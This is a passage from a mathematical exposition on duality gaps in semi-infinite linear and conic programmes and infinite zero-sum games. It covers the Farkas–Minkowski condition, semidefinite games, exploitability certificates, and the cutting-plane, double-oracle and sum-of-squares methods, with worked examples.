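Let us write each constraint of the gap example as a triple containing the coefficient of u, the coefficient of z and the right-hand side. The constraints are then

(1, 0, −1) and (1, 1/n, 0) for n = 1, 2, 3, ….

We can derive further inequalities by adding non-negative multiples of these triples and by lowering the right-hand side, which means adding a positive multiple of (0, 0, −1). The inequalities we can derive this way form a convex cone.

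The inequality u ≥ 0 holds for every solution, and its triple is (1, 0, 0). This triple is the limit of the triples (1, 1/n, 0), but it is not in the cone. If a triple in the cone has middle entry 0, no constraint that involves z contributes to it, so (1, 0, b) is in the cone only if b ≤ −1.

The same thing can happen in any semi-infinite system that has a solution. The closure of the cone contains every linear inequality that all solutions satisfy, while the cone contains only those that follow from finitely many constraints. The minimum depends on the closure, and the finite-support dual depends on the cone. In the example, adding the limit constraint u ≥ 0 closes the gap. So does changing the objective from u to u + z/k for any positive integer k, because one of the constraints then gives the bound 0. The dual value is therefore 0 for objectives arbitrarily close to u but −1 for u itself.

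For a particular programme, only the limit points that correspond to its objective matter. Goberna, López and Volle make this precise for convex programmes in *New Glimpses on Convex Infinite Optimization Duality*. They prove that the dual has an optimal solution and there is no duality gap exactly when a set built from the objective and the constraints contains all its limit points that lie on one particular line.

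### Why bounded semi-finite games have no gap

In the truncated versions of the example, u stays at −1 only because z grows without limit. Player I's probabilities cannot grow without limit, because they lie in a compact simplex.

Adding the constraint z ≤ B to the example, for some B ≥ 1, shows the effect of compactness. If we keep only the first N of the constraints u + z/n ≥ 0, with N ≥ B, the minimum is now −B/N, which tends to 0 as N grows. The dual solution with weight 1 on the Nth of these constraints and weight 1/N on z ≤ B has the same value. The gap has therefore closed, but no dual solution attains 0, because weight on any constraint u + z/n ≥ 0 requires some weight on z ≤ B, which lowers the bound. The same kind of failure occurs in a semi-finite game where Player II has no optimal strategy.

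Another explanation uses the Slater condition, which requires some point to satisfy every inequality constraint strictly. Player I's programme meets this condition when payoffs are bounded, since setting v to 1 less than the lowest possible payoff leaves a margin of at least 1 in every constraint. But the condition alone doesn't rule out a gap in the finite-support dual, because the gap example also meets it at u = 1 and z = 0, with a margin of at least 1 in every constraint.

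The condition guarantees more when there are finitely many constraints. Goberna, López and Volle note that it then ensures that a convex programme has no duality gap and that its dual has an optimal solution. Player II's programme has m constraints, one for each of Player I's actions. For any finite-support q, Player II can satisfy all of them strictly by choosing w above the largest expected payoff. The dual of Player II's programme is Player I's, so the two values agree and Player I has an optimal strategy. This gives another proof of the semi-finite minimax theorem, in which the lower bound on payoffs ensures that the value is finite.

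The dual of the gap example has no such room, because its non-negative weights must make λ₁ + λ₂/2 + λ₃/3 + … equal 0, the smallest total they can produce.

Slack in Player II's constraints guarantees an optimal strategy only for Player I. In the two-row game with columns (1, −1 + 1/n) and (−1 + 1/n, 1), both programmes satisfy the Slater condition and have value 0, but Player II has no optimal strategy.

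### The Farkas–Minkowski condition

A system of linear inequalities has the Farkas–Minkowski property if every linear inequality that holds for all its solutions follows from finitely many of its members. Goberna, López and Pastor (1981), in *Farkas-Minkowski Systems in Semi-Infinite Programming*, show that a system with a solution has this property exactly when the convex cone of derivable inequalities is closed. López and Vercher state that the property is necessary and sufficient for "uniform duality", in which the gap is zero and the dual has an optimal solution for every linear objective that is bounded on the solutions.

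For a semi-finite game with bounded payoffs, we can restate the property in terms of strategies. Suppose we subtract a fixed amount hᵢ from every payoff in row i. The constraints of the original game have the Farkas–Minkowski property exactly when Player II has an optimal strategy in every game that we can make in this way. The reason is that the inequality

v ≤ h₁p₁ + … + hₘpₘ

holds for all feasible p and v if and only if the altered game has a value of at most 0. To derive it from finitely many constraints, we need a finite mixture of Player II's actions whose expected payoff is at most hᵢ in each row i. When the altered game's value is exactly 0, such a mixture is an optimal strategy.

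So the property is stronger than the existence of an optimal strategy in one game. If Player II can also play the column (0, 0) in the two-row game, that column is optimal. Subtracting 1 from the first row and adding 1 to the second turns the column (1, −1 + 1/n) into (0, 1/n), so Player II can bring the cap as close to 0 as desired. But every payoff in the second row is now positive, so no strategy has cap 0. The property holds if the set of payoff vectors is closed and bounded, because shifting the rows preserves both conditions.

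Soyster's 1975 paper used linear programming over cones to establish values and optimal strategies for semi-infinite games. The two-row game has the same form and bounded payoffs but no optimal strategy for the column player, so a result of this kind for that player needs either a condition on the columns or a wider class of strategies. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* credits Tijs with later using semi-infinite programming to prove the minimax theorem and the existence of an optimal strategy for one of the players.

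López and Vercher extended the theory to convex payoffs in *Convex semi-infinite games* (1986). Player I chooses a function from an infinite family of convex functions, and Player II chooses a point of a closed convex set C in n-dimensional space. The infinite family belongs to Player I, as in the mirror version of the semi-finite theorem. C may be unbounded, but the minimax theorem requires a condition on its directions of recession, the directions in which one can travel forever without leaving C. Player II always has an optimal strategy, and Player I has one if a certain infinite system has the Farkas–Minkowski property.

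The gap example shows why unbounded sets need such a condition. Player II chooses a number z ≥ 0, and Player I chooses either 0, for a payoff of −1, or a positive integer n, for a payoff of −z/n. Every z has a cap of 0, since Player I can make −z/n arbitrarily close to 0. Player I can guarantee −1 by choosing 0, but any strategy that sometimes chooses a positive integer has a guarantee of −∞, because Player II can make z arbitrarily large. If Player II uses only single points, as in the paper, the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 0. Restricting z to [0, B] closes the gap, but Player I then has no optimal strategy.

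The gap would disappear if Player II could randomise over infinitely many points. If Player II chooses 2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …, the mean of z is infinite and every positive integer gives Player I an expected payoff of −∞. Player I's best reply is then 0, so the cap falls to −1.

### Gaps that depend on the choice of dual

A more general dual than the finite-support one replaces the list of weights with a linear rule that assigns a number to each sequence of real numbers in some chosen space. The rule must assign a non-negative number to every non-negative sequence. When applied to the sequence of a variable's coefficients in the constraints, it must give that variable's coefficient in the objective. Applying the rule to the right-hand sides then gives a lower bound on the minimum.

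In the gap example, the coefficients of u are 1, 1, 1, …, those of z are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and the right-hand sides are −1, 0, 0, …. The rule "take the limit" gives 1 for u and 0 for z, which match the objective's coefficients, and 0 for the right-hand sides. The bound is therefore 0 and the gap disappears.

Basu, Martin and Ryan (2013), in *On the sufficiency of finite support duals in semi-infinite linear programming*, use a similar example in which the gap is infinite. Minimise u subject to

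u + z/i² ≥ 2/i for i = 1, 2, 3, ….

The point (u, z) = (1/δ, δ) satisfies every constraint for any δ > 0, and u tends to 0 as δ grows. No feasible solution has u ≤ 0, so the infimum is 0 and the programme does not attain it. The finite-support dual has no feasible solution, because every constraint has a positive coefficient on z. The limit rule again gives a dual value of 0.

This rule works for convergent sequences, and Basu and colleagues show that it extends to all bounded sequences. It cannot extend to all real sequences. For every M, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … is at least as large, term by term, as the sequence that is 0 before position M and M from position M onward. An extended rule would therefore have to assign 1, 2, 3, … a number that is at least M for every M, and no real number is.

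They also prove that, on the space of all real sequences, every admissible rule is a list of finitely many weights. On that space, a larger class of dual variables can never close a gap that the finite-support dual leaves open. This answers a question from Anderson and Nash's 1987 book on infinite-dimensional linear programming.

The 2015 paper treats the space as a modelling choice. The smallest possible space contains only combinations of the coefficient sequences and the right-hand side. Basu and colleagues prove that, when the programme is feasible and bounded, the dual for this space has an optimal solution and there is no duality gap. The rule must meet more requirements on a larger space, so if duality fails for one space, it fails for every larger one.

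A larger space also allows more changes to the constraints. Basu and colleagues ask whether a dual solution gives the correct change in the minimum when the right-hand sides change slightly in a given direction. Suppose we relax the constraint u + z/n ≥ 0 to u + z/n ≥ −εn. For every ε > 0, the point with u = −1 and z = 1/(4ε) becomes feasible, and the minimum drops from 0 to −1. No finite rate per unit of ε can describe this drop. The changes −n form an unbounded sequence, so the dual for bounded sequences cannot be used to predict their effect.

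In games with bounded payoffs, the rules on bounded sequences correspond to finitely additive strategies. In the two-row game, Player II can attain the value 0 by giving total probability 1/2 to the columns (1, −1 + 1/n) and 1/2 to the other columns, with probability 0 on every finite set of columns. The larger dual therefore has an optimal solution, although the finite-support dual has none.

### Games over cones

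A conic programme replaces inequalities with the requirement that certain vectors belong to convex cones. Linear programmes use the cone of vectors with no negative entries. The corresponding games have a bilinear payoff, and each player chooses a point from a slice of a cone. In a finite game, for example, a mixed strategy is a vector with no negative entries whose coordinates add up to 1.

*On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* proves that these games have a value and both players have optimal strategies if the slices are bases of closed cones in reflexive Banach spaces, which include all finite-dimensional spaces. A base is a slice taken by a linear function from the interior of the dual cone, and it is compact in a suitable sense. The proof adds a constant to the payoffs so that one of the two associated conic programmes is strictly feasible (the Slater condition).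 Duality then gives the minimax theorem. A more general theorem in the same paper covers semi-infinite games with finite-support strategies, assuming that the associated programmes have no duality gap.

The converse holds only "almost always". The paper takes a feasible conic programme whose dual is also feasible and builds a game from the constraints. Player I chooses a normalised candidate solution, Player II chooses normalised weights on the constraints, and the payoff is the weighted total of the left-hand sides. If the game's value is positive, Player I has a strategy that makes every left-hand side positive. Adding this strategy to any feasible solution of the original programme creates slack in every constraint, so there is no gap. A negative value likewise creates slack in the dual. If the value is 0, we may not be able to tell from the game whether there is a gap.

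Semidefinite programming provides examples. A semidefinite programme minimises a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix X, subject to linear constraints and the condition that X is positive semidefinite, which means that no eigenvalue is negative. This condition implies that no diagonal entry is negative and that X₁₁X₂₂ is at least the square of X₁₂. So if a diagonal entry is 0, all other entries in its row and column are 0 too.

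Consider the positive semidefinite 3 × 3 matrices with

X₃₃ − 2X₁₂ ≥ 1 and −X₂₂ ≥ 0.

The second constraint forces X₂₂ to be 0, which forces X₁₂ to be 0 as well, so X₃₃ must be at least 1. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* computes the optimal values for several objectives:

| Objective to minimise | Minimum | Dual maximum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂₂ + X₃₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
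| X₃₃ − X₁₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₃₃ − 2X₁₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every programme in the table attains its optimal value. The game built from the constraints is the same in all three cases and has value 0, so its value cannot determine the gap.

For the first objective, the dual maximises λ₁ over weights λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 for which the matrix with rows (0, λ₁, 0), (λ₁, 1 + λ₂, 0) and (0, 0, 1 − λ₁) is positive semidefinite. The 0 in the top-left corner forces λ₁ to be 0. As in the earlier gap example, relaxing a constraint slightly changes the answer. If X₂₂ may be as large as ε, we can take X₁₁ = 1/ε, X₁₂ = −1, X₂₂ = ε and X₃₃ = 0, which reduces the objective from 1 to ε. The entry X₁₁ has to grow without limit as ε shrinks to 0, just as z did.

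Such cases are exceptional. *On the Equivalence of Semidefinite Programming and Zero-Sum Semidefinite Games* (Elliott, Ickstadt and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, among feasible semidefinite programmes, those that fail the Slater condition form a set of measure zero. If a programme and its dual both satisfy the condition, there is no gap and both have optimal solutions.

Semidefinite games never have a duality gap. In the games that Ickstadt, Theobald and Tsigaridas (2022) study in *Semidefinite Games*, each player chooses a positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal entries add to 1. These matrices form a compact convex set, so optimal strategies exist, and Ickstadt and colleagues compute them with a dual pair of semidefinite programmes. Restricting both players to diagonal matrices gives the mixed strategies of an ordinary matrix game.

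### What a positive game value proves

The equivalence between finite linear programmes and matrix games goes back to a symmetric game that George Dantzig built in 1951 from a programme and its dual. An optimal strategy consists of a scaled solution x, scaled dual weights λ and a scaling factor t. Dividing x and λ by t gives optimal solutions of both programmes, but t can be 0 even when such solutions exist. Ilan Adler solved this problem with a different reduction, and Bernhard von Stengel later solved it by giving Player I an additional action that makes t = 0 unprofitable for Player II.

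Elliott and colleagues extend von Stengel's construction to semidefinite programmes. We can think of Player II as proposing a pair of solutions scaled by a factor t, while Player I chooses a requirement and receives the amount by which the proposal violates it. The requirements are that both solutions are feasible and that the objective of the original programme does not exceed that of the dual. Player I's additional action gives a payoff of the total size of the two scaled solutions minus Mt, where M is a fixed bound on the size of the unscaled solutions. The value of the game is never negative, because Player I can secure 0 by ignoring the additional action and playing the remaining symmetric game.

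Elliott and colleagues prove that the value is 0 if and only if the two programmes have a strongly optimal pair, meaning optimal solutions with equal objective values. Any optimal strategy of Player II then has t > 0 and yields such a pair.

They apply the construction to the programme above whose optimal values are 1 and 0. The original symmetric game has an optimal strategy with t = 0, which gives no information about the solutions. The modified game has a positive value, so no strongly optimal pair exists.

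For M = 1, the value is exactly 1/13, although the gap between the programmes is 1. Player II can keep every violation to at most 1/13 by proposing X₁₁ = 4/13, X₁₂ = −2/13, X₂₂ = X₃₃ = λ₁ = 1/13, λ₂ = 0 and t = 6/13, with the other entries of X equal to 0. Player I can guarantee 1/13 by giving probability 4/13 to each of the programme's two constraints, 2/13 to the comparison of objectives and 3/13 to the additional action. As M grows, Player II can propose matrices with a larger X₁₁ and smaller violations, so the value tends to 0 while the gap remains 1.

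A positive value therefore does not prove that there is a gap or measure its size. The value of the game is also positive when the optimal values are equal but one programme does not attain its value, and when one programme has no feasible solution. In some infeasible cases, the optimal strategies certify the infeasibility. In the example, both programmes are feasible and attain their optimal values, so the lack of a strongly optimal pair must come from a gap. We know this from solving the programmes, not from the value of the game.

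## How to check that a pair of strategies is optimal

Given a proposed pair of strategies p and q, we can try to compute the guarantee g(p) and the cap c(q) without knowing the value of the game, or even whether it has one. Their difference is the exploitability of the pair. If L is the lower value and U the upper value, adding and subtracting both gives

c(q) − g(p) = [L − g(p)] + [U − L] + [c(q) − U].

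The three terms are Player I's shortfall from the lower value, the duality gap, and Player II's excess over the upper value. None can be negative, because no guarantee exceeds L, no cap is below U, and L never exceeds U.

If the exploitability is 0, the game has a value and both strategies are optimal. If the exploitability is ε, the duality gap is at most ε, and each strategy is within ε of the best its player can secure. In a game with a positive gap, every pair's exploitability is at least as large as the gap, so this method can't prove that a pair is optimal.

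Exploitability also splits into the amounts that the players could gain by changing strategy alone:

c(q) − g(p) = [c(q) − A(p, q)] + [A(p, q) − g(p)].

Player I could gain the first amount and Player II the second, or come arbitrarily close. So if neither player could gain more than ε, the gap is at most 2ε.

### Saddle points

A game has a saddle point in mixed strategies exactly when it has no duality gap and both players attain the value.

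To prove this, suppose (p, q) is a saddle point. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the exploitability is 0. By the identity, there is no gap, g(p) = L and c(q) = U. Conversely, suppose the game has value v, p guarantees v and q has cap v. Then

v = g(p) ≤ A(p, q) ≤ c(q) = v,

so neither player can gain. The converse works for any optimal p and any optimal q, so in a game with a value the players don't need to coordinate on a particular pair.

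*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) lists several conditions as equivalent to a saddle point for continuous payoffs on compact sets. One is that p attains the lower value and q attains the upper value. The equivalence holds for those games, which have no duality gap, but security strategies in the Sion–Wolfe game meet the same condition without forming a saddle point.

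Another condition on the list is that A(p, q) equals the value. Every saddle point meets it, but so do some pairs that are not optimal. In the three-by-three game solved at the start, Row 1 earns the value, 1/2, against Player II's optimal strategy, but guarantees only −1. To check optimality, we need the worst case for each strategy as well as the payoff when they are played against each other.

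### Exploitability when there is a gap

Suppose the players of the Sion–Wolfe game round the probabilities in their security strategies to two decimal places:

| Player | Actions | Rounded probabilities | Result | Distance from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | Guarantee 0.33 | 0.0033 |
| II | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | Cap 0.43 | 0.0014 |

The rounded pair has an exploitability of 0.100. The lowest possible in this game is 2/21, or about 0.095, so the pair is within 0.005 of the best. This comparison requires knowing the gap. From the exploitability alone, we could conclude only that neither strategy falls short of optimal by more than 0.100, and we could not rule out another strategy for p's player that guarantees 0.43.

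If p and q are exact security strategies, the exploitability equals the gap, so the two players' possible gains add up to the gap. At least one player therefore gains by departing, but not always both. Let Player II mix 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with the exact probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The division of the gains then depends on which security strategy Player I uses:

| Player I's probabilities on 0, 1/2, 1 | Expected payoff | Player I could gain | Player II could gain |
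|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/21 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 | 8/21 | 1/21 | 1/21 |
| 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 3/7 | 0 | 2/21 |

Each of these strategies has the best possible guarantee, so what a player could gain against one particular opponent does not measure how good the player's strategy is.

### One reply for all rivals, or a reply for each

To show that p is a security strategy, we must show that no other strategy p′ guarantees more. This means that for every p′ and every ε > 0, Player II has a reply that keeps the payoff against p′ to at most g(p) + ε. The reply may depend on p′.

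If there is no gap and Player II has an optimal strategy q, we can check whether p is optimal by computing c(q) and comparing it with g(p). If they are equal, no other strategy for Player I guarantees more than p.

In the Sion–Wolfe game, every q has a cap of at least 3/7, so the best single q proves only that no strategy guarantees more than 3/7, although the true limit is 1/3. Choosing from a finite list of replies after seeing p′ gives no better bound, because Player I can guarantee at least the upper value, 3/7, when Player II may use only finitely many actions. The proof that the lower value is 1/3 needed infinitely many replies because Player II had to name a number just below 1/2, and how close it had to be depended on the rival p′.

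| Situation | What proves that no rival guarantees more than p |
|---|---|
| No gap, and Player II attains the value | One q with c(q) = g(p) |
| No gap, but Player II only approaches the value | Strategies q₁, q₂, … whose caps tend to g(p) |
| A gap | A rule that gives a reply to each rival |

### A sequence of certificates

Any strategy q for Player II is a certificate for Player I's strategy p, because no strategy for Player I guarantees more than c(q). When Player II cannot attain the value, no single certificate proves that p is optimal, but a sequence of certificates can.

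In the two-row game without an optimum for Player II, Player I's strategy (1/2, 1/2) guarantees 0, and Player II can hold the expected payoff to at most 1/(2n) by mixing the nth pair of columns. Taking n = 50 shows that no strategy for Player I guarantees more than 0.01. Since the bound holds for every n, no strategy guarantees a positive amount, so (1/2, 1/2) is optimal. Checking the first million values of n numerically would prove only that it is within 0.0000005 of optimal.

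Statisticians use the same argument to show that a rule is minimax. Nature, as Player I, chooses a real number θ. The statistician, as Player II, observes X from the normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, estimates θ, and loses the squared error. The rule that estimates θ by X has expected loss 1 for every θ, so its cap is 1.

To show that no rule has a lower cap, we need priors with guarantees close to 1. Let θ have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance t. The estimate aX has expected loss

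a² + (1 − a)²θ²,

which averages to a² + (1 − a)²t under the prior. This is lowest at a = t/(1 + t), where it equals t/(1 + t). No other rule has a lower average loss, because the best estimate under squared error is the mean of θ given X, and for this prior that mean is exactly tX/(1 + t). So the prior guarantees t/(1 + t).

| Prior variance t | Guarantee of the prior | Exploitability when paired with X |
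|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The guarantees tend to 1, so the game has value 1 and X is minimax.

No prior attains this value. For a normal observation X with mean θ and variance 1, the mean of θ given X = x is x + m′(x)/m(x), where m is the density of X under the prior. This equals x everywhere only if m is constant, and a constant density on the whole line cannot have total probability 1. So under any prior, the conditional mean differs from X and has an average loss below 1.

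The certificates work because we pair each prior with X, which is not a best reply to any of them. The best reply to the prior with t = 99 is 0.99X, whose expected loss is about 101 at θ = 1,000 and grows without limit as θ moves away from 0. Pairing this prior with 0.99X would therefore make the exploitability infinite, even though the expected loss the prior guarantees is within 0.01 of the value.

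### Cutting planes for semi-finite games

In these examples we could calculate guarantees and caps by hand. In general, computing g(p) means minimising A(p, y) over an infinite set, and we also need a way to find good candidates for p and q. In a semi-finite game where Player I has m actions, the cutting-plane method does both:

1. Choose a finite set F of Player II's actions.
2. Solve the finite game in which Player II may use only F. This gives a value v and optimal strategies p and q.
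3. Find the action y in the whole of Y that minimises A(p, y). This gives the guarantee of p.
4. Stop if v is within ε of the best guarantee found so far. Otherwise add y to F and return to step 2.

Each new action adds a constraint to Player I's linear programme and cuts off part of the set of candidate solutions, which gives the method its name. Player I has all m actions in every round, so the cap of q in the full game is v, and only Player II's replies have to be searched.

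The game with payoffs y and (1 − y)², whose value is about 0.38197, shows how quickly this can work. We start with F = {0, 1}:

| Round | Probability of x₁ | Cap v | Guarantee | New reply y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.5556 | 0.3889 | 0.3819 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 0.5294 | 0.3824 | 0.3805 | 7/16 |

The guarantee drops in round 4, but we can pair Player I's strategy from round 3 with Player II's from round 4. This pair has an exploitability of about 0.0004.

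Bounded payoffs are enough to make the method stop. Let all payoffs lie between −M and M, and let pₖ, yₖ and vₖ be Player I's strategy, the new reply and the value in round k. In any later round j, the action yₖ belongs to F, so A(pⱼ, yₖ) ≥ vⱼ. Let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in pⱼ and pₖ. Replacing pⱼ with pₖ changes the expected payoff by at most Md, so

g(pₖ) = A(pₖ, yₖ) ≥ vⱼ − Md.

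The pair formed by pₖ and Player II's strategy from round j therefore has exploitability at most Md. Player I's strategies lie in a compact simplex, so two of them will eventually be as close together as we like. Y can be any set, as in the semi-finite minimax theorem. The argument also gives another proof that bounded semi-finite games have no gap.

A best reply may not exist. For example, against (1/2, 1/2) in the two-row game, every column has a better one after it. A reply within δ of the infimum is enough for the check, but it adds δ to the bound.

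This argument doesn't show that the method is fast. Oustry and Cerulli (2023), in *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles*, prove that the error after k rounds is at most a constant divided by k + 2 if the objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. The objective in a game's linear programme is linear, so their bound does not apply to it. In the problems where the bound does apply, a single weighted average of the old constraints can replace them all, so the list of constraints need not keep growing.

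### The double-oracle method

If both players have infinitely many actions, we can use the double-oracle method, which keeps a finite set of actions for each player. In each round, we solve the finite game on these sets, find each player's best reply among all actions, and stop if the exploitability is at most ε. Otherwise we add the replies to the sets and repeat. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the method in 2003 for large finite games, where it must end because the players eventually run out of new actions.

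Adam and colleagues extend the double oracle method to games with compact action sets and continuous payoffs. For every ε > 0, the method stops after finitely many rounds with a pair of finite-support strategies whose exploitability is at most ε. With ε = 0, it may run forever, but some subsequence of the strategy pairs converges, and the limit of every convergent subsequence is a saddle point.

The method stops after finitely many rounds. By uniform continuity, there is a distance r > 0 such that moving one player's action by less than r changes the payoff by at most ε/2. Let v be the value of the finite game in some round. Player I's strategy earns at least v against each of Player II's current actions, so it earns at least v − ε/2 against Player II's new reply if that reply is less than r from one of them. If Player I's new reply is also less than r from one of Player I's current actions,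 the cap is at most v + ε/2 and the method stops. In every other round, at least one player adds an action that is at least r from all of that player's earlier ones. Because the action sets are compact, this can happen only finitely many times.

One of the test games used by Adam and colleagues has actions in [−1, 1] and payoff

A(x, y) = 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y.

Its value is −0.48. Starting with the single action 0 for each player, the method gives:

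| Round | Player I's strategy | Player II's strategy | Guarantee | Cap | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0 (5/9), 0.75 (4/9) | 0 (1/2), 1 (1/2) | −1.833 | −0.219 | 1.615 |
| 4 | 0 (0.467), 0.375 (0.533) | −1 (0.225), 1 (0.775) | −0.550 | −0.480 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.1875 (0.933), 0.375 (0.067) | −1 (0.1875), 1 (0.8125) | −0.484 | −0.467 | 0.018 |

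The exploitability rises twice before it falls, so a rise in one round doesn't mean the method is failing. As before, we can combine strategies from different rounds. Player I's strategy from round 5 and Player II's from round 4 have an exploitability of less than 0.005. For ε = 0.1, the argument above gives an upper bound of about 840 rounds, but the method needs only four. In experiments by Adam and colleagues, the method converged faster than fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past actions.

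The double oracle algorithm is much slower in some games. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, give finite games played over several moves in which the number of rounds the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the size of the game. In their partially observable stochastic games, this happens however the algorithm breaks ties, while in their extensive-form games it depends on unfavourable tie-breaking.

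In the Sion–Wolfe game, the method can never stop if ε is below 2/21. Even a single round may fail, because the best reply may have to be the largest number below 1/2, and no such number exists.

*CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses learning to choose the starting sets for a series of inspection games with the same actions but different payoffs. A model trained on solved games proposes actions for the next one, and the double-oracle method then searches all the actions, up to 9,880 per player, before accepting a pair. A poor proposal can waste time, but it can't make the method accept a bad pair, because a pair's exploitability doesn't depend on how it was found. Under a fixed limit on rounds, *CAP-DO* certified more games and needed fewer full searches than starting from scratch.

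Wang and colleagues also show how accurate an old certificate remains when the payoffs change. If each payoff changes by at most δ, the cap and the guarantee of a fixed pair each change by at most δ, so its exploitability changes by at most 2δ. Their proof that the method finishes requires finite action sets and exact replies, but these bounds also hold for infinite games.

### When the search for replies is imperfect

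Suppose a search finds the reply x′ to q and the reply y′ to p, and better replies may exist. The true cap is at least A(x′, q) and the true guarantee is at most A(p, y′), so the measured exploitability

A(x′, q) − A(p, y′)

is never more than the true one. A bad search therefore makes a pair look better than it is. On the even grids of the Sion–Wolfe game, a search limited to grid points finds an exploitability of 0 for the grid's optimal strategies, although their true exploitability is 2/5.

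If the payoff is smooth enough, we can bound the error of a grid search. In the polynomial game above, the payoff changes by at most 11 per unit of x and at most 10 per unit of y. With 1,001 evenly spaced points in [−1, 1], every action is within 0.001 of a grid point. The search therefore understates the cap by at most 0.011 and overstates the guarantee by at most 0.010, so adding 0.021 to the measured exploitability gives a reliable upper bound. In d dimensions, the same spacing requires 1,001^d points, which soon becomes impractical.

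The search for a best reply can sometimes be exact even when there are infinitely many strategies. Adam and colleagues solve a version of Colonel Blotto in which a player's result on a battlefield rises linearly with the difference in troops until it reaches a full win. The best reply to a finite mixture of allocations can then be found by solving a mixed-integer linear programme, for which standard solvers find the true optimum.

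A search can also return a bound along with its reply, as Oustry and Cerulli assume. In a game, it would return a reply y′ and a number b ≤ g(p). The true exploitability is then at most c(q) − b, so it is safe to stop when this difference is small, even if y′ is not the best reply.

Li, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?*, study games in which Player I chooses x from a large finite set, such as patrol routes, and Player II chooses y from a compact infinite set, such as vectors of attack probabilities. The payoff is continuous in y for each x. The theorem by Adam and colleagues applies to these games, because a finite set is compact and the payoff is jointly continuous when x takes only finitely many values. Li, Wang and Chen nevertheless present them as a case that earlier convergence results do not cover.

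Li and colleagues add an analysis of approximate replies. If Player I's replies are within ε₁ of the best and Player II's are within ε₂, the method stops after finitely many rounds at a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε + ε₁ + ε₂. The extra terms appear because computing exploitability from approximate replies can introduce an error of up to ε₁ in the cap and ε₂ in the guarantee.

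Their experiments use reinforcement learning to find the replies, and no theorem gives values for ε₁ and ε₂. On problems with 20 locations, they report exploitabilities of 0.05 for a covering-salesman game, 0.10 for a vehicle-routing game and 0.03 for a patrolling game, all within 25 rounds. The true exploitabilities could be higher if there are better replies than the learned ones.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) faces the same problem, so it calls its result only an "empirical equilibrium". One side searches a finite library of attack policies exactly, but the other side's replies come from reinforcement learning, and their error is unknown. However, a learned reply that allows no captures must be a best reply, because the payoff cannot be below 0. A final solution with no captures is therefore a true equilibrium, provided that the estimated payoffs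 are accurate.

### Sum-of-squares certificates

For polynomial payoffs, an algebraic identity can replace the search. In the test game above, let Player I choose 0.2 and let Player II choose 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. Expanding the payoffs gives

−0.48 − A(x, q) = 2(x − 0.2)²,

A(p, y) + 0.48 = 0.4(1 − y²).

The right-hand sides are never negative for actions in [−1, 1], so the first identity shows that q has a cap of at most −0.48, and the second shows that p guarantees at least −0.48. Readers can check the whole proof by multiplying out two polynomials.

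Parrilo, in *Polynomial games and sum of squares optimization* (2006), shows how to find such identities. The payoff depends on q only through finitely many moments, which are the averages of y, y² and so on. In this game, with μ₁ and μ₂ for the averages of y and y², a number c is an upper bound on the cap if

c − A(x, q) = 2x² + (2μ₂ − 5μ₁)x + μ₁ + c

is non-negative for every x in [−1, 1]. A polynomial of even degree in one variable is non-negative on that interval exactly when it has the form

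s₀(x) + (1 − x²)s₁(x),

where s₀ and s₁ are sums of squares of polynomials. A semidefinite programme can find s₀ and s₁, and can also impose the conditions that make μ₁ and μ₂ the moments of some distribution on [−1, 1], which here are μ₁² ≤ μ₂ ≤ 1.

For a fixed μ₂, the lowest possible c is −0.08 − 0.4μ₂, reached when 5μ₁ − 2μ₂ = 0.8. Player II therefore wants μ₂ to be as large as possible. Setting μ₂ = 1 gives μ₁ = 0.56 and c = −0.48. Only −1 and 1 have a square of 1, so Player II must play −1 with probability 0.22 and 1 with probability 0.78 to average 0.56. An optimal strategy gives probability only to points where the right-hand side of the relevant identity is 0, which are x = 0.2 for Player I, and y = −1 and y = 1 for Player II.

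Parrilo proves that a single semidefinite programme and its dual give the value and optimal strategies of any polynomial game of this kind. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker had listed finding a general method for solving infinite zero-sum games as an open problem, and had singled out polynomial-like games. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* still describes their questions as only partially resolved.

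Computer solutions usually satisfy these identities only approximately. On [−1, 1], the error is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the coefficients, so we can raise the cap or lower the guarantee by that amount to get a rigorous bound. Sometimes we can only approximate the exact answer, because it can't be written as a finite decimal or a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. For example, Parrilo cites a game with rational payoffs, found by Glicksberg and Gross, whose value is transcendental.

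A non-negative polynomial in several variables need not be a sum of squares. If a polynomial is strictly positive on a compact set defined by polynomial inequalities, Putinar's theorem gives a sum-of-squares certificate under a mild condition on those inequalities, but the squares may need a high degree. In *Semidefinite Programming for Min-Max Problems and Games*, Laraki and Lasserre (2008) therefore solve a sequence of semidefinite programmes of increasing degree, whose optimal values converge to the value of the game.

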